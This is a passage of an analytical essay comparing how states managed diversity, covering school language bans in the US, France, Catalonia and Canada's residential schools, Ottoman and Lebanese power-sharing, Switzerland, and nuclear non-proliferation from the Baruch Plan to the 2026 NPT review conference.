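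These findings conflict with Fouka's less than they seem to. Lleras-Muney and Shertzer studied mostly skills and earnings, while Fouka studied loyalties, and a man can speak perfect English and still give his son a German name. Lleras-Muney and Shertzer also followed foreign-born men of every nationality into adulthood, while Fouka followed the American-born sons of Germans. Lleras-Muney and Shertzer did find no effect on whether immigrants were veterans, but their data came from the 1940 census, before the United States had entered the war. Only 2% of the men in their sample had served, so this measure could hardly have detected a change in patriotism.

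Fouka says that the ban had no clear assimilating effect on average and mainly widened the gap between people with two German parents and those with one. Her 2023 presentation lists the early twentieth-century United States among the cases of null effect. Together, the two studies suggest that the laws did little to speed up assimilation and probably made some of the most attached families more German.

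### Two cases where schools changed people

Blanc and Kubo (2021), in *Schools, Language, and Nations*, estimate that only a tenth of the population of France spoke French at the time of the Revolution. The rest spoke Breton, Basque, Occitan, Alsatian and many other languages and dialects. In 1794 the revolutionary politician Bertrand Barère wanted schools to spread French, and he and his allies wanted the other languages to disappear. Effective schooling took much longer to establish, with major laws passed in 1833 and the early 1880s.

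In *The Making of France*, the latest version of their study, Blanc and Kubo (2026) compare places that fell just on either side of a cut-off for state-sponsored education (a regression discontinuity design). These places should otherwise have been much alike, so a difference in the language people later spoke there is probably due to the schools. They conclude that state schooling did make the population speak a common language. The change depended heavily on educated local elites and on how much people wanted schooling. Another version, *French*, also reports effects on identity and ideology in the twentieth century.

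French was useful to ambitious villagers, who needed it to become clerks, teachers or railway employees. But teachers also used humiliation. They commonly hung an object, such as a wooden clog, around the neck of a child caught speaking the local language. The child could get rid of it by catching another offender, and whoever had it at the end of the day was punished. In *Rewriting the Nation*, Maillard draws on the recollections of pupils and teachers to describe how this new national identity led to the loss of languages and made speakers feel ashamed.

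Catalonia is a more recent success. Francisco Franco's dictatorship excluded Catalan from Spain's schools for decades. After democracy returned, the regional government made education bilingual in 1983 and gradually turned Catalan into the main teaching language. *Education, Language and Identity* (Clots-Figueras and Masella, 2013) compared people with different amounts of schooling under the new system. Those who had been taught more in Catalan were more likely to say they felt more Catalan than Spanish, even if their parents had no Catalan origins. As Fouka notes, they were also more likely to support Catalanist parties.

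Catalonia can count as evidence for either uniformity or pluralism. Spain as a whole became more plural when it let the region run its own schools, as the Holy Roman Empire did when it let each prince choose a religion. But within Catalonia, the regional government now decided which language children would learn in, including the many whose families had moved there from the rest of Spain. Those families had good reasons to go along, since Catalan helped with jobs and social life and their children still learned Spanish. The reform also shows that a government can shape identity through schools without banning anyone's language. But it made fewer people feel primarily Spanish, so a government in Madrid would be unlikely to consider it successful integration.

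### Canada's residential schools

In Fouka's account, a ban backfires because parents can respond at home. From the 1880s the Canadian government tried to prevent such a response by placing Indigenous children in boarding schools that it funded and churches ran. Prime Minister John A. Macdonald told Parliament in 1883 that the children should be kept from their parents' influence. In 1920 Duncan Campbell Scott, the senior official in charge of Indian Affairs, said the policy would continue until Canada had absorbed every Indian into the general population.

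*Honouring the Truth, Reconciling for the Future*, the 2015 report of the Truth and Reconciliation Commission of Canada, estimates that at least 150,000 First Nations, Inuit and Métis children passed through Canada's residential schools before the last ones closed in the late 1990s. The commission, an official inquiry, heard from more than 6,000 witnesses, most of them former pupils. Under a 1920 law, officials could compel attendance, police could take children who did not go, and parents who kept them at home risked fines or prison. Staff punished pupils for speaking their own languages and often separated brothers from sisters.

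Many children died in Canada's residential schools. In 1907 Peter Bryce, the chief medical officer for Indian Affairs, collected records on 1,537 pupils from 15 schools and found that nearly a quarter had died, mostly from tuberculosis. The government rejected most of his recommendations, and in the early 1940s pupils were still dying at nearly five times the rate of other Canadian children their age. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission later identified about 3,200 deaths across the system, about a third of them with no name recorded, and warned that the true number was higher because many records were missing.

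Physical and sexual abuse was also widespread. About 38,000 former pupils later applied for compensation under a scheme for the most serious cases. Most children got little education. For decades many schools had pupils spend half the day on farm work, laundry or cleaning, and few pupils got beyond the primary grades.

The commission called the policy "cultural genocide" and linked it to continuing problems with health, schooling and family life. It noted that the share of Indigenous people with an Indigenous mother tongue fell from 26% in 1996 to 14.5% in 2011. In 1996, the Royal Commission on Aboriginal Peoples had reached similar conclusions about the schools' lasting harm. These inquiries relied on archives and testimony and had no comparison group like Fouka's. Migration to cities and English-language television probably also contributed to the loss of languages. The archives and testimony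 are still enough to establish that the schools took children by force and that thousands died there.

The schools destroyed a great deal but did not achieve Scott's aim. Indigenous peoples remained politically distinct, and former pupils led some of their most effective organisations. George Manuel, who attended the school at Kamloops, became president of the National Indian Brotherhood in 1970. Phil Fontaine spoke publicly in 1990 about the abuse he suffered, and later helped negotiate the settlement that created the commission. Canada's government apologised in 2008, a century after Bryce's warning.

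### What separates success from backlash

In a 2023 presentation, Fouka named three conditions that make assimilation through schools more likely to succeed: an attainable goal, large benefits from education and from adopting the majority identity, and strict enforcement. The cases support the first two better than the third. Canada enforced its policy the most harshly and still failed to assimilate its Indigenous population as intended. Indigenous pupils got little useful schooling, and graduates who had done everything the schools demanded still faced discrimination.

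Blanc and Kubo's finding about the demand for education suggests that coercion in French schools worked best on families who already had reasons to learn French. Immigrants to the United States had strong reasons to learn English and were already doing so. The American bans could therefore add little to their skills, but could still offend parents who valued German. Those parents could also fall back on churches and Sunday schools. Fouka also counts the Prussian campaign to Germanise Polish-speaking pupils as a case of backlash. Poles could similarly fall back on the Catholic Church, and in 1906 tens of thousands of their children went on strike against religious lessons in German.

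This pattern appears in a handful of cases, and each study measures something different. Blanc and Kubo's main result is about which language people spoke, while Fouka's is about names, marriages and military service. French policy might look less successful if someone had counted the Breton families who spoke French in public and resented it at home.

Even when a language ban succeeds in spreading the national language, the benefits may not justify the harm. The case for the French policy is that a common language opened up jobs, let citizens deal with officials and courts, and helped to hold a fragmented country together. Most of these benefits came from learning French, which children could have done without giving up Breton. Banning other languages interferes with a community's thick norms far more than the fairly thin rule that every school must teach the national language. Lleras-Muney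 and Shertzer cite an experiment by Slavin and colleagues that randomly assigned pupils to bilingual teaching or English immersion and found no difference in their English. If that holds more widely, banning the home language does harm without improving what children learn.

A French official of the 1880s might have replied that the republic needed loyalty as well as language skills, and that regional languages sustained loyalties to the Church or to a local community. Schools probably did strengthen national identity, but that does not show that they needed to shame children to do it. The loss of a language is also hard to reverse. Breton had about a million speakers in the mid-twentieth century and roughly 200,000 by 2018, most of them elderly, although Breton-language schools had been open since 1977.

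## Power-sharing in the Ottoman Empire and Lebanon

The Ottoman sultans ruled Greeks, Serbs, Armenians, Arabs, Jews and many other peoples for centuries, and for most of that time they made no serious effort to make them speak Turkish. Muslims were about two-thirds of the population, and most Christians and Jews kept their own clergy, schools and family law. Braude (2014), in *Christians and Jews in the Ottoman Empire*, notes that decades of conflict in former Ottoman lands have made some people nostalgic for the empire, while others blame it for the conflicts. One of those lands, Lebanon, later gave each religious community a fixed share of the state. The Ottoman and Lebanese arrangements both kept the peace for a time before ending in mass killing.

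### How the communities governed themselves

Islamic law offered Christians and Jews a kind of contract, the *dhimma*. The ruler protected their lives and worship, and in return they accepted a lower rank and paid special taxes, including a poll tax. They could repair churches and synagogues but not build new ones, and these buildings had to be lower than mosques. Church bells and public processions were illegal. Under the Ottomans, non-Muslims also paid higher customs duties. Officials varied a good deal in how strictly they applied these rules.

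Within these limits, the communities ran many of their own affairs. Their clergy ruled on marriage, divorce and inheritance, their congregations ran schools, and their leaders often divided the tax bill among the members and collected it. An Armenian widow in a dispute over her husband's estate could go to her own clergy or to the local Islamic court, and court records show that Christians and Jews often chose the Islamic court. Braude cautions that too few records of the other tribunals survive to tell which was more popular.

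The authorities also kept Christian groups from suppressing one another by holding each to what it already had. Braude thinks this is why more varieties of Christianity survived under Muslim rule than under Christian rule. The reference year of 1624 did something similar in Germany, but German Protestants had princes with armies to defend their rights, while Ottoman Christians mostly relied on the sultan's goodwill.

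The sultans also used a great deal of force. From the late fourteenth century until the seventeenth, their agents took perhaps one in forty Christian boys from Balkan villages, converted them to Islam and trained them as soldiers and officials. This broke Islamic law, but some of the boys rose to high office. Sokollu Mehmed Pasha, born an Orthodox Serb, served three sultans as grand vizier. After conquering Constantinople in 1453, Mehmed II repopulated the city by forcing Greeks, Jews, Armenians and Turks to move there from other towns.

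Non-Muslims in the Ottoman Empire kept most of their thick norms, so the arrangement counts as pluralism. But Christians usually had to convert to Islam to reach the highest offices. The arrangement was therefore also a form of domination by McGarry's test, which is whether a group is excluded from public power.

### Was there a "millet system"?

Historians of the Ottoman Empire have long doubted the tidy textbook account of its *millets*, or religious communities. In that account, Mehmed II sorted his non-Muslim subjects into three *millets* (Orthodox, Armenian and Jewish) and gave the head of each authority over its members throughout the empire. Ueno (2025), in *Burying the Millet System*, traces this theory to a work of 1937 and a more influential one of 1957. Political scientists and sociologists still cite the theory as a model of coexistence.

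The Armenians had no patriarch in Constantinople before the conquest, and many of them ignored or opposed the one the Ottomans promoted there. The chief rabbi's authority probably did not extend beyond the city. Braude describes arrangements that varied with time and place.

Ueno divides the Ottoman government's relations with the churches into three stages. Until the late seventeenth century, the government mainly wanted revenue from them. Then Catholic missionaries began to win over its Christian subjects, and it strengthened the Orthodox and Armenian patriarchs to stop the missionaries. From the mid-nineteenth century, it tried to control the clergy because it feared they would give foreign powers an excuse to intervene.

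Historians disagree about the system's last stage. *Millet System*, an encyclopedia entry, argues that nineteenth-century reformers largely created the system when they first tried to impose uniform rules on all non-Muslim communities. A summary of Ueno's later research from Osaka Metropolitan University (2026) says that *millet* was only a vague word for a people, and that non-Muslims themselves popularized it after about 1805, when it was coming to mean a modern nation. On either view, the arrangements that lasted for centuries were loose and improvised. The more uniform version came late, when the empire was already in trouble, so its short life is weak evidence against uniform rules.

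### Reform, nationalism and foreign protectors

In 1839 Sultan Abdülmecid I promised security of life, honour and property to all his subjects, "of whatever Religion or sect they may be", as translated in the Center for History and New Media's *The Gulhane Proclamation (1839)*. A second edict followed in 1856. *Reform in the Ottoman Empire, 1856-1876* (Davison, 1963) describes it as the culmination of pressure from Britain and France, the empire's allies in the Crimean War. The edict opened government jobs to people of every religion. Under its terms, as given in World History Commons' *Ottoman Bill of Rights*, mixed courts would hear commercial and criminal cases between members of different faiths, and each witness would swear an oath according to his own faith.

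But the text in *Hatt-ı Hümayun of Sultan Abdülmecid I* (2021) also confirms all the privileges earlier sultans had granted to non-Muslim communities. The government was trying to make everyone equal as Ottomans while preserving the separate communities. Many Muslims resented losing their superior rank. In 1860, fighting between Druze and Maronites (Eastern-rite Catholics) turned into massacres of Christians on Mount Lebanon, and mobs killed thousands more in Damascus.

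Nationalism was a harder problem, because communities based on faith did not match the nations that people now wanted. The Greeks revolted in 1821. Braude argues that they were partly defending freedoms they already had, since Sultan Mahmud II was trying to restore direct rule over provinces that had largely run themselves. *Purifying Istanbul* (Ueno, 2025) describes how the government responded by distrusting its other non-Muslim subjects too. The government hanged the Orthodox patriarch, although he had condemned the revolt. The Orthodox community split in 1870, when Bulgarians who were tired of Greek bishops obtained their own church.

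Foreign governments used the communities to gain influence in the empire. Russia cited a 1774 treaty to claim a right to protect all Orthodox Christians there, while France acted as protector of the Catholics, and Britain of the few Protestants and sometimes the Jews. According to *Millet System*, this protection was often the first stage of invasion and annexation. Ottoman officials therefore had some reason to see a minority as a foothold for an enemy.

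The violence grew as the empire shrank. Balkan armies killed or drove out hundreds of thousands of Muslims, and many of the refugees settled in Anatolia. Massacres in 1894–1896 killed perhaps 100,000 or more Armenians. The Committee of Union and Progress, a movement that had turned to Turkish nationalism, took full control in 1913, and from 1915 it deported and murdered the Armenians of Anatolia. Braude says the Committee aimed to reduce Armenians to less than 10% of the population everywhere in the empire, and puts the dead at 1.5 million. Other estimates start at around 600,000.

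By then the government had abandoned pluralism for the most extreme form of forced homogenisation, so the genocide is mainly evidence against that strategy. But the older order had left the Armenians very vulnerable. They were legally a separate people, had no army, and had foreign sympathisers who made them look disloyal. They shared towns with Muslims and had no compact territory that could break away as Greece and Serbia had. Because Russia supported the Armenians, their persecution also fits Mylonas's expectation that states exclude minorities backed by an enemy.

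### Lebanon's fixed shares

After the massacres of 1860, the sultan and the European powers gave Mount Lebanon a Christian governor and a council with seats for each sect. Mount Lebanon stayed mostly peaceful until the First World War. In 1920 France, which had taken over the area, created a much larger Lebanon by adding the coastal cities, the Bekaa valley and the south, where many more Muslims lived. A 1932 census put Christians at slightly over half of the residents.

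Lebanon became independent in 1943 on the basis of an unwritten agreement, the National Pact, between its Maronite president, Bechara El Khoury, and its Sunni prime minister, Riad Al Solh. Christians would stop looking to France for protection, and Muslims would stop seeking union with Syria or a wider Arab state. The president would always be a Maronite and the prime minister a Sunni, and by custom the speaker of parliament came to be a Shia. Christians would have six seats in parliament for every five held by Muslims, with the Druze counted as Muslims. The number of seats was therefore always a multiple of eleven, with 55 in the first parliament (30 Christian and 25 Muslim) and 44, 66, 77 or 99 in later ones.

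The population changed and the ratio did not. Muslims had more children, and Christians were more likely to emigrate. If *c* is the Christian share of the population, the number of Muslims per Muslim seat, divided by the number of Christians per Christian seat, is:

R = (6/5) × (1 − *c*)/*c*

The two sides are equally represented (R = 1) when Christians are 6/11 of the population, or about 55%. In a country of 2.5 million people, 40% of them Christian, a 99-seat parliament would have about 18,500 Christians for each of its 54 Christian seats and 33,300 Muslims for each of its 45 Muslim seats, so R would be 1.8. This gap can widen through population change alone, without any action by politicians.

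| Date | Christian share of population | Christian to Muslim seats | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1932 census | about 51% | 6 to 5 | 1.15 |
| Mid-1970s | perhaps 40% | 6 to 5 | 1.8 |
| Just after the war, if the share was still 40% | perhaps 40% | 1 to 1 | 1.5 |
| 2020s | about 30% | 1 to 1 | 2.3 |

Only the first population share comes from a census, because Lebanon has not held one since. A new census would have shown which communities were over-represented, and the leaders who benefited from the old one could block it. The Shia had the strongest complaint. They were poorer than the other large communities and growing quickly, but in 1968 they had 19 of 99 seats and no claim to the presidency, which held most of the executive power.

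### Consociationalism and its critics

Lebanon was one of the main examples of consociationalism, a form of power-sharing for deeply divided countries. Lijphart (1998) recalls first calling the idea the "politics of accommodation" in a 1968 study of his native Netherlands. In a 1977 book he defined it by four features. The leaders of all the main groups govern together in a grand coalition. Each group can veto decisions that threaten its vital interests. Seats, public jobs and public money go to the groups in proportion to their size. Each group runs its own affairs in areas such as schooling and family law.

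Horowitz, his best-known critic, agrees with him about the underlying problem. Where people vote by ethnic group, the losers of an election may look like permanent losers, and may feel shut out of the community as well as the government (Horowitz 1993). Both camps expect ethnic parties and want them to share power (Horowitz 2014), but they disagree about how. Consociationalists require a coalition after the election and protect each group with quotas and vetoes. In *Constitutional Design*, Horowitz contrasts this with giving politicians reasons to be moderate, such as voting rules that make candidates seek support outside their own group.

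Horowitz objects that guaranteed shares harden the divisions they are meant to manage. Quotas go to religious communities, so a party that ignores religion has none. A politician whose seat belongs to one community gains little by appealing to anyone outside it, and if he compromises, a rival from his own community can call him a traitor.

Lijphart replies that the divisions already exist, and that plain majority rule would permanently shut smaller groups out of power. He adds that the law need not name the groups. Under proportional representation, any group that wins enough votes gets seats, whether or not it is ethnic, and its share changes with its support. *Constitutional Design for Divided Societies* (2004) recommends such elections together with a parliamentary government, though it also allows a constitution to prescribe the ethnic make-up of the cabinet. Proportional representation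 addresses the complaint about Lebanon's parliamentary seats better than the one about its presidency, since three communities cannot hold one office in proportion.

Lebanon does not fit either theory neatly, because its elections already had some of the incentives Horowitz wants, yet civil war broke out in 1975. Voters of every sect in a district voted for all of its seats, so candidates competed against members of their own sect and needed votes from the others. In one district in 1968, which had two Shia seats, one Sunni and one Greek Orthodox, the main contest was between two mixed-sect lists, each led by a member of the same powerful Shia family.

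### Was the design to blame?

The fighting began in April 1975 between Christian militias and Palestinian armed groups, who had no place in the pact. Palestinian refugees had been in Lebanon since 1948, and many more fighters arrived after Jordan expelled them in 1970 and 1971. The fighters attacked Israel from Lebanese territory, and Israel struck back. Many Muslims supported the Palestinians, while many Christians wanted the army to stop them. The government needed both communities, so it could neither support the Palestinians nor use the army against them. Syria sent troops in 1976, Israel invaded in 1978 and 1982, and around 150,000 people died in the war.

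The ratio of Christian to Muslim seats in parliament was a grievance, and in 1975 a coalition of mostly Muslim and left-wing parties demanded an end to sectarian representation. But later events suggest that the ratio was not the main cause of the war. In February 1976 the president, with Syrian support, offered an equal split of seats, and the fighting continued. In 1989 Lebanese members of parliament meeting in Taif, Saudi Arabia, agreed to the same split and moved much of the president's power to a cabinet divided equally between Christians and Muslims. The war ended in 1990, after the Syrian army defeated the general who had rejected the agreement.

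The present figures support the same conclusion, since Christians are now more over-represented than they were in 1975, yet Lebanon has not had another civil war. Exhaustion and the Syrian troops who stayed until 2005 are part of the explanation. The Shia movement Hezbollah also kept its weapons, which gave it power beyond its seats. The fixed share probably made the state too weak and distrusted to cope with a regional conflict, which then made the civil war long and deadly.

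In the Ottoman case, the effects of unequal rank and foreign protection are harder to separate. Because Christians ranked below Muslims, they had reason to welcome foreign protectors, and this protection in turn gave Muslims a reason to refuse them equality.

### Switzerland

Switzerland also had a civil war, in November 1847, when the mostly Protestant and liberal cantons defeated an alliance of seven Catholic ones. It lasted under a month and killed about a hundred people. The constitution of 1848 created a federal government but left schools, churches and police largely to the cantons. The winners held all seven seats in the federal cabinet until 1891. The main parties did not begin dividing the seats by an unwritten formula until 1959, and they changed that formula in 2003 as the vote shifted.

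Swiss divisions of language and religion cut across each other. Zurich is German-speaking and historically Protestant, Lucerne German-speaking and Catholic, Geneva French-speaking and Protestant, and Fribourg mostly French-speaking and Catholic. French-speaking Catholics in Fribourg sided with Lucerne in the quarrel over the Jesuits, but with Geneva in 1914, when French speakers sympathised with France and many German speakers with Germany.

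Most people in the Swiss canton of Bern were German-speaking Protestants, but people in the Jura region in the north-west spoke French. Those in the northern Jura were also mainly Catholic, so they differed from the canton's majority in both language and religion. A separatist movement grew there, and some of its members carried out arson and bombings in the 1960s. In votes held in 1974 and 1975, the northern districts chose to leave Bern, while the southern districts, which were French-speaking but Protestant, chose to stay. The new canton of Jura was created in 1979.

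This supports the idea that cross-cutting divisions keep the peace, but Switzerland was also lucky in its neighbours. Austria and France sympathised with the Catholic side in 1847, but the war ended before they could do much to help. Later the great powers mostly respected Swiss neutrality. Nobody knows how the cantons would have coped if foreign armies had supported different sides.

| Measure | Ottoman communities | Lebanon, 1943–1975 | Switzerland since 1848 |
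|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | More than four centuries, in changing forms | 32 years | More than 175 years |
| Cost in coercion and violence | Legal inequality, deportations and the taking of boys, then massacres and genocide as the order broke down | Fairly low except in 1958, then a long civil war | Low, with some violence over the Jura |
| Survival of shocks | Good until rival powers took up the minorities | Survived a short civil conflict in 1958, but not the regional conflict of the 1970s | Good, including two world wars fought around it |
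| Capacity to correct errors | Good for local disputes, slow on inequality | Poor, with no new census and no change in the ratio | Good on borders and coalitions, slow elsewhere: women could not vote nationally until 1971 |

The Taif agreement has now lasted longer than the pact of 1943. It provides for the eventual abolition of sectarian quotas, but the leaders who hold office through those quotas have never abolished them. Those leaders left the presidency vacant from October 2022 to January 2025, during a banking collapse, because they could not agree on a Maronite to fill it.

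## Nuclear weapons from the Baruch Plan to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

By the end of 1945, the two atomic bombs that the United States dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki had killed roughly as many people as Lebanon's civil war later did in fifteen years. If the danger from a single rule-breaker ever justifies central control, it should do so in the case of nuclear weapons.

The United States was then the only country with the bomb. But in September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American wartime science, had argued that the American and British lead would last three or four years at most, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

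### What the United States proposed

The Acheson-Lilienthal report, an American government study of March 1946, rejected the simplest rule, a ban, if it relied on inspection alone. The report states that such agreements offer "no prospect for security", in a passage quoted in HistoryCentral's *Baruch Plan for Atomic Weapons*. The plants that make reactor fuel can also make bomb material, so an inspector at a nationally owned plant would have to guess what its owners intended.

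On 14 June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented the American plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. His speech, printed in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), proposed an International Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage every nuclear activity dangerous to world security. The Authority would control uranium and thorium supplies, run the plants that made bomb material and have the sole right to research atomic explosives. Countries could do safer work, such as making radioactive tracers, under licence.

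International ownership would make cheating easier to recognise. If only the Authority could lawfully run a dangerous plant, inspectors who found anyone else running one would know it was a violation without having to determine its purpose.

Baruch also wanted swift punishment for violations, and he insisted that no great power could use its Security Council veto to protect a violator. The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of its existing ones and hand over its know-how only once a system of control was working effectively.

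The plan depended on consent, so it was not forced homogenisation. But the Authority would have come closer to a singleton than any institution before or since, at least for one technology. Baruch otherwise wanted as little interference as possible with each country's economy.

### The Soviet reply and the vote

Five days later, the Soviet Union replied with Andrei Gromyko's (1946) *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons*, which would have immediately banned making and using atomic weapons. Governments would have had to destroy their stocks within three months of ratification, and the veto would have remained, according to an American chronology in ICAAD's collection of nuclear documents. Only the United States had atomic weapons at the time, with about nine bombs.

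Each side wanted the other to take the first irreversible step. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its mines and laboratories to foreigners while the United States still had the bomb. Under Gromyko's, the United States would have given up the bomb before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building one.

On 30 December 1946 the commission approved the principles of the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. According to a press report in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*, the approved document put the ban on atomic weapons inside a comprehensive control treaty, while Gromyko still demanded an early convention banning them. The Soviet Union could block the plan in the Security Council, so the vote had no practical effect.

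The Soviet explanation for the Baruch Plan's failure is that its terms were one-sided. Nuremberg Media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021) takes this view, noting that the new system would have worked by majority vote and that the United States commanded the majority.

Others think Joseph Stalin wanted his own bomb whatever the terms. He had ordered a crash programme in August 1945. The introduction to the Soviet papers in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* concludes that he and his foreign minister followed the talks carefully but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or desirable. If so, dropping the demand about the veto would probably not have saved the plan. The two explanations are compatible, though, since expecting to lose every vote would have given Stalin a good reason to want a bomb.

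The plan would have been hard to enforce even if the Soviet Union had agreed to it. Baruch wanted the Authority's plants spread around the world, and he admitted that a country that seized one might have a bomb within 12 months. Even without the veto, punishing the Soviet Union or the United States would have meant a world war.

The remaining option was to impose control by force. In the late 1940s, the philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested that the West threaten the Soviet Union with war if it refused international control. American leaders never tried this. They had few bombs, and the Red Army was in the middle of Europe.

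### The bargain of 1968

By 1964 Britain, France and China had also tested nuclear bombs. The United States and the Soviet Union both worried that other countries would follow, especially West Germany, and together they drafted the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). It opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970.

The central rule of the Non-Proliferation Treaty is narrow. States without nuclear weapons promise not to make or acquire them, and states that have them promise not to pass them on. Members can be monarchies, democracies or communist dictatorships, and can keep conventional armies of any size.

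The treaty recognises a country as a nuclear-weapon state only if it exploded a device before 1 January 1967. Like the German reference year of 1624, this date avoids arguments about who deserves what but shuts out newcomers. India first tested in 1974, so it could join only by giving up its weapons.

In return, the other members have a right to civilian nuclear energy, and Article VI requires the nuclear powers to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, though it sets no deadline. Members without nuclear weapons must also let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, inspect their nuclear material, but the five recognised nuclear powers do not have to.

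The NPT is therefore a hybrid. It leaves nearly all thick norms alone, but it applies its one narrow rule unequally and backs it with intrusive checks. It also lets countries own dangerous plants that international inspectors visit, an arrangement the Acheson-Lilienthal report called unsafe.

### How inspectors look for missing material

Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) describes three parts of this checking, known as safeguards: accounts of nuclear material, reviews of each plant's design, and visits to verify what the state has declared. The accounts work like a shop's stocktaking:

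missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 300 kg of plutonium, receives 500 kg and ships 450 kg. It should have 350 kg left. If inspectors measure 344 kg, 6 kg is unaccounted for. Someone may have stolen it, it may be stuck in the pipes, or the measurements may be slightly wrong.

The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb. Suppose that inspectors want a 95% chance of noticing a loss of that size, and accept a false alarm 5% of the time. The standard error of their measurements must then be no more than:

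8 / (1.645 + 1.645) ≈ 2.4 kg

This is possible at a small plant. But a very large plant that extracts plutonium from spent fuel might handle 8,000 kg a year, and an error of 1% would be 80 kg, or ten bombs' worth. Inspectors therefore measure the plant's stock more often and put cameras and seals on tanks and doors. They also review the design to look for pipes that could carry material around the measuring points.

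Safeguards have had one notable success and one notable failure. In 1992 inspectors analysed samples from North Korea and found that it had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. Iraq, however, ran a large secret weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors regularly visited its declared sites. The IAEA discovered the full extent only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War. In 1997 it introduced the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to undeclared locations.

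### Regional zones and supplier controls

Groups of countries have added stricter rules of their own. Treaties in Latin America, the South Pacific, South-East Asia, Africa and Central Asia ban nuclear weapons from whole regions, including weapons that belong to an outside power. The Kazakh delegation marked the Central Asian zone's twentieth anniversary at the 2026 treaty conference (The Astana Times, *Third Time is the Сharm*, 2026). Argentina and Brazil, former nuclear rivals, set up a joint agency in 1991 through which each country's inspectors check the other's plants.

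Countries that export nuclear technology also coordinate. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor from Canada, using heavy water from the United States. In response, the main exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members and sets conditions for selling nuclear equipment. Its rules did not stop the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan from selling enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea through a private network. In 2008, the group exempted India from its main condition because the United States urged it to.

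This is polycentric governance, although the Security Council, where the five recognised nuclear powers have vetoes, has the strongest means of enforcement.

### The record so far

The treaty has 191 members, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). Nine states have nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that a president in the 1970s might face 15 to 25 nuclear-armed states. NTI, a nuclear security organisation in Washington, credits the treaty and the system around it with preventing the number from reaching 30 or 40.

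| Outcome | States |
|---|---|
| Recognised as nuclear powers by the treaty | United States, Russia, Britain, France, China |
| Never joined, and built weapons | India, Pakistan, Israel |
| Joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested in 2006 | North Korea |
| Built six bombs, dismantled them and joined in 1991 | South Africa |
| Gave up Soviet weapons on their territory | Belarus, Kazakhstan, Ukraine |
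| Abandoned programmes or serious plans | Argentina, Brazil, Libya, South Korea, Sweden, Taiwan and others |
| Breached safeguards, according to the IAEA's board | Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Romania, Syria |

Only one of the states that joined the treaty without nuclear weapons has since built them. The treaty may not fully explain this record, because states chose whether to join, and three that badly wanted the bomb stayed out. Kennedy also gave his numbers as a warning, to win support for arms control, so the gap between them and the outcome does not measure what the treaty achieved.

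### Why so few states built the bomb

Many countries that could have built nuclear weapons had an ally that already had them. West Germany, Japan and South Korea relied on American protection, which the United States could threaten to withdraw. It used such pressure on South Korea in the 1970s and on Taiwan in the 1970s and 1980s, and both gave up their weapons work. The Soviet Union controlled its own allies more directly. On this account, the two superpowers did more than the treaty to limit the spread of nuclear weapons.

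Sweden does not fit this explanation well, because it had no formal ally. It gave up its plans in the 1960s, partly because they were expensive and unpopular and partly because it expected American help in a war. Argentina and Brazil wound down their rivalry as elected governments replaced military ones. South Africa dismantled its bombs as Cuban troops left Angola and white rule was ending.

None of these decisions obviously needed the NPT. But South Africa could prove it had disarmed because the IAEA already had inspectors and a method for checking. A government may also be willing to do without the bomb as long as its neighbours do, and it can use inspections to check whether they have the bomb. Alliances and domestic politics probably explain why particular countries stopped, while the treaty made it less risky for their neighbours to stop too.

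Force is the most doubtful explanation. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and some historians think the raid pushed Saddam Hussein into the much larger secret programme that inspectors later missed.

### Accidents and inequality

The rule against spreading nuclear weapons does little about the weapons that already exist. In 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs, one of which went through most of the steps needed to explode. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles approaching, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm.

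The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because a quite dangerous world could easily have had the same history. If the risk had been 1% in every year since the Soviet test of 1949, the chance of reaching 2026 without a nuclear war would have been 0.99⁷⁷, or about 46%.

Critics also object that the treaty lets five countries keep weapons it forbids to everyone else. Indian officials have called this "nuclear apartheid". The five were supposed to disarm. BASIC's *A Broken Bargain* argues that states increasingly treat non-proliferation and disarmament as separate duties, although the treaty links them. A rival 2017 treaty bans nuclear weapons for every member, but no nuclear-armed state has joined.

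Defenders reply that a non-nuclear state gets most of its security from its neighbours' restraint. Argentina is safer because Brazil has no bomb, whatever the United States does with its own. They can also point out that the number of warheads worldwide fell from about 70,000 in 1986 to 12,241 in January 2025. The 2025 figure is from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, as cited in Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026).

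The first reply is stronger because it explains why states would stay in a treaty they think is unfair, though it does not make the treaty fair. The cuts in warheads came mainly from the end of the Cold War and from separate agreements between Washington and Moscow, the last of which has expired.

### The position in late 2026

That agreement, New START, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. It also allowed short-notice inspections, which stopped during the Covid pandemic and Moscow then refused to resume, according to To Vima's *New START nuclear treaty set to expire raising global concerns*. In September 2025, President Putin offered to observe the limits for another year. President Trump first called this a good idea and then said in January, "If it expires, it expires", according to NTI. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

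In May, the NPT's five-yearly review conference ended without an agreed document for the third consecutive time. The immediate cause was a sentence declaring that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) cites diplomats as saying that the United States insisted on the sentence. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites.

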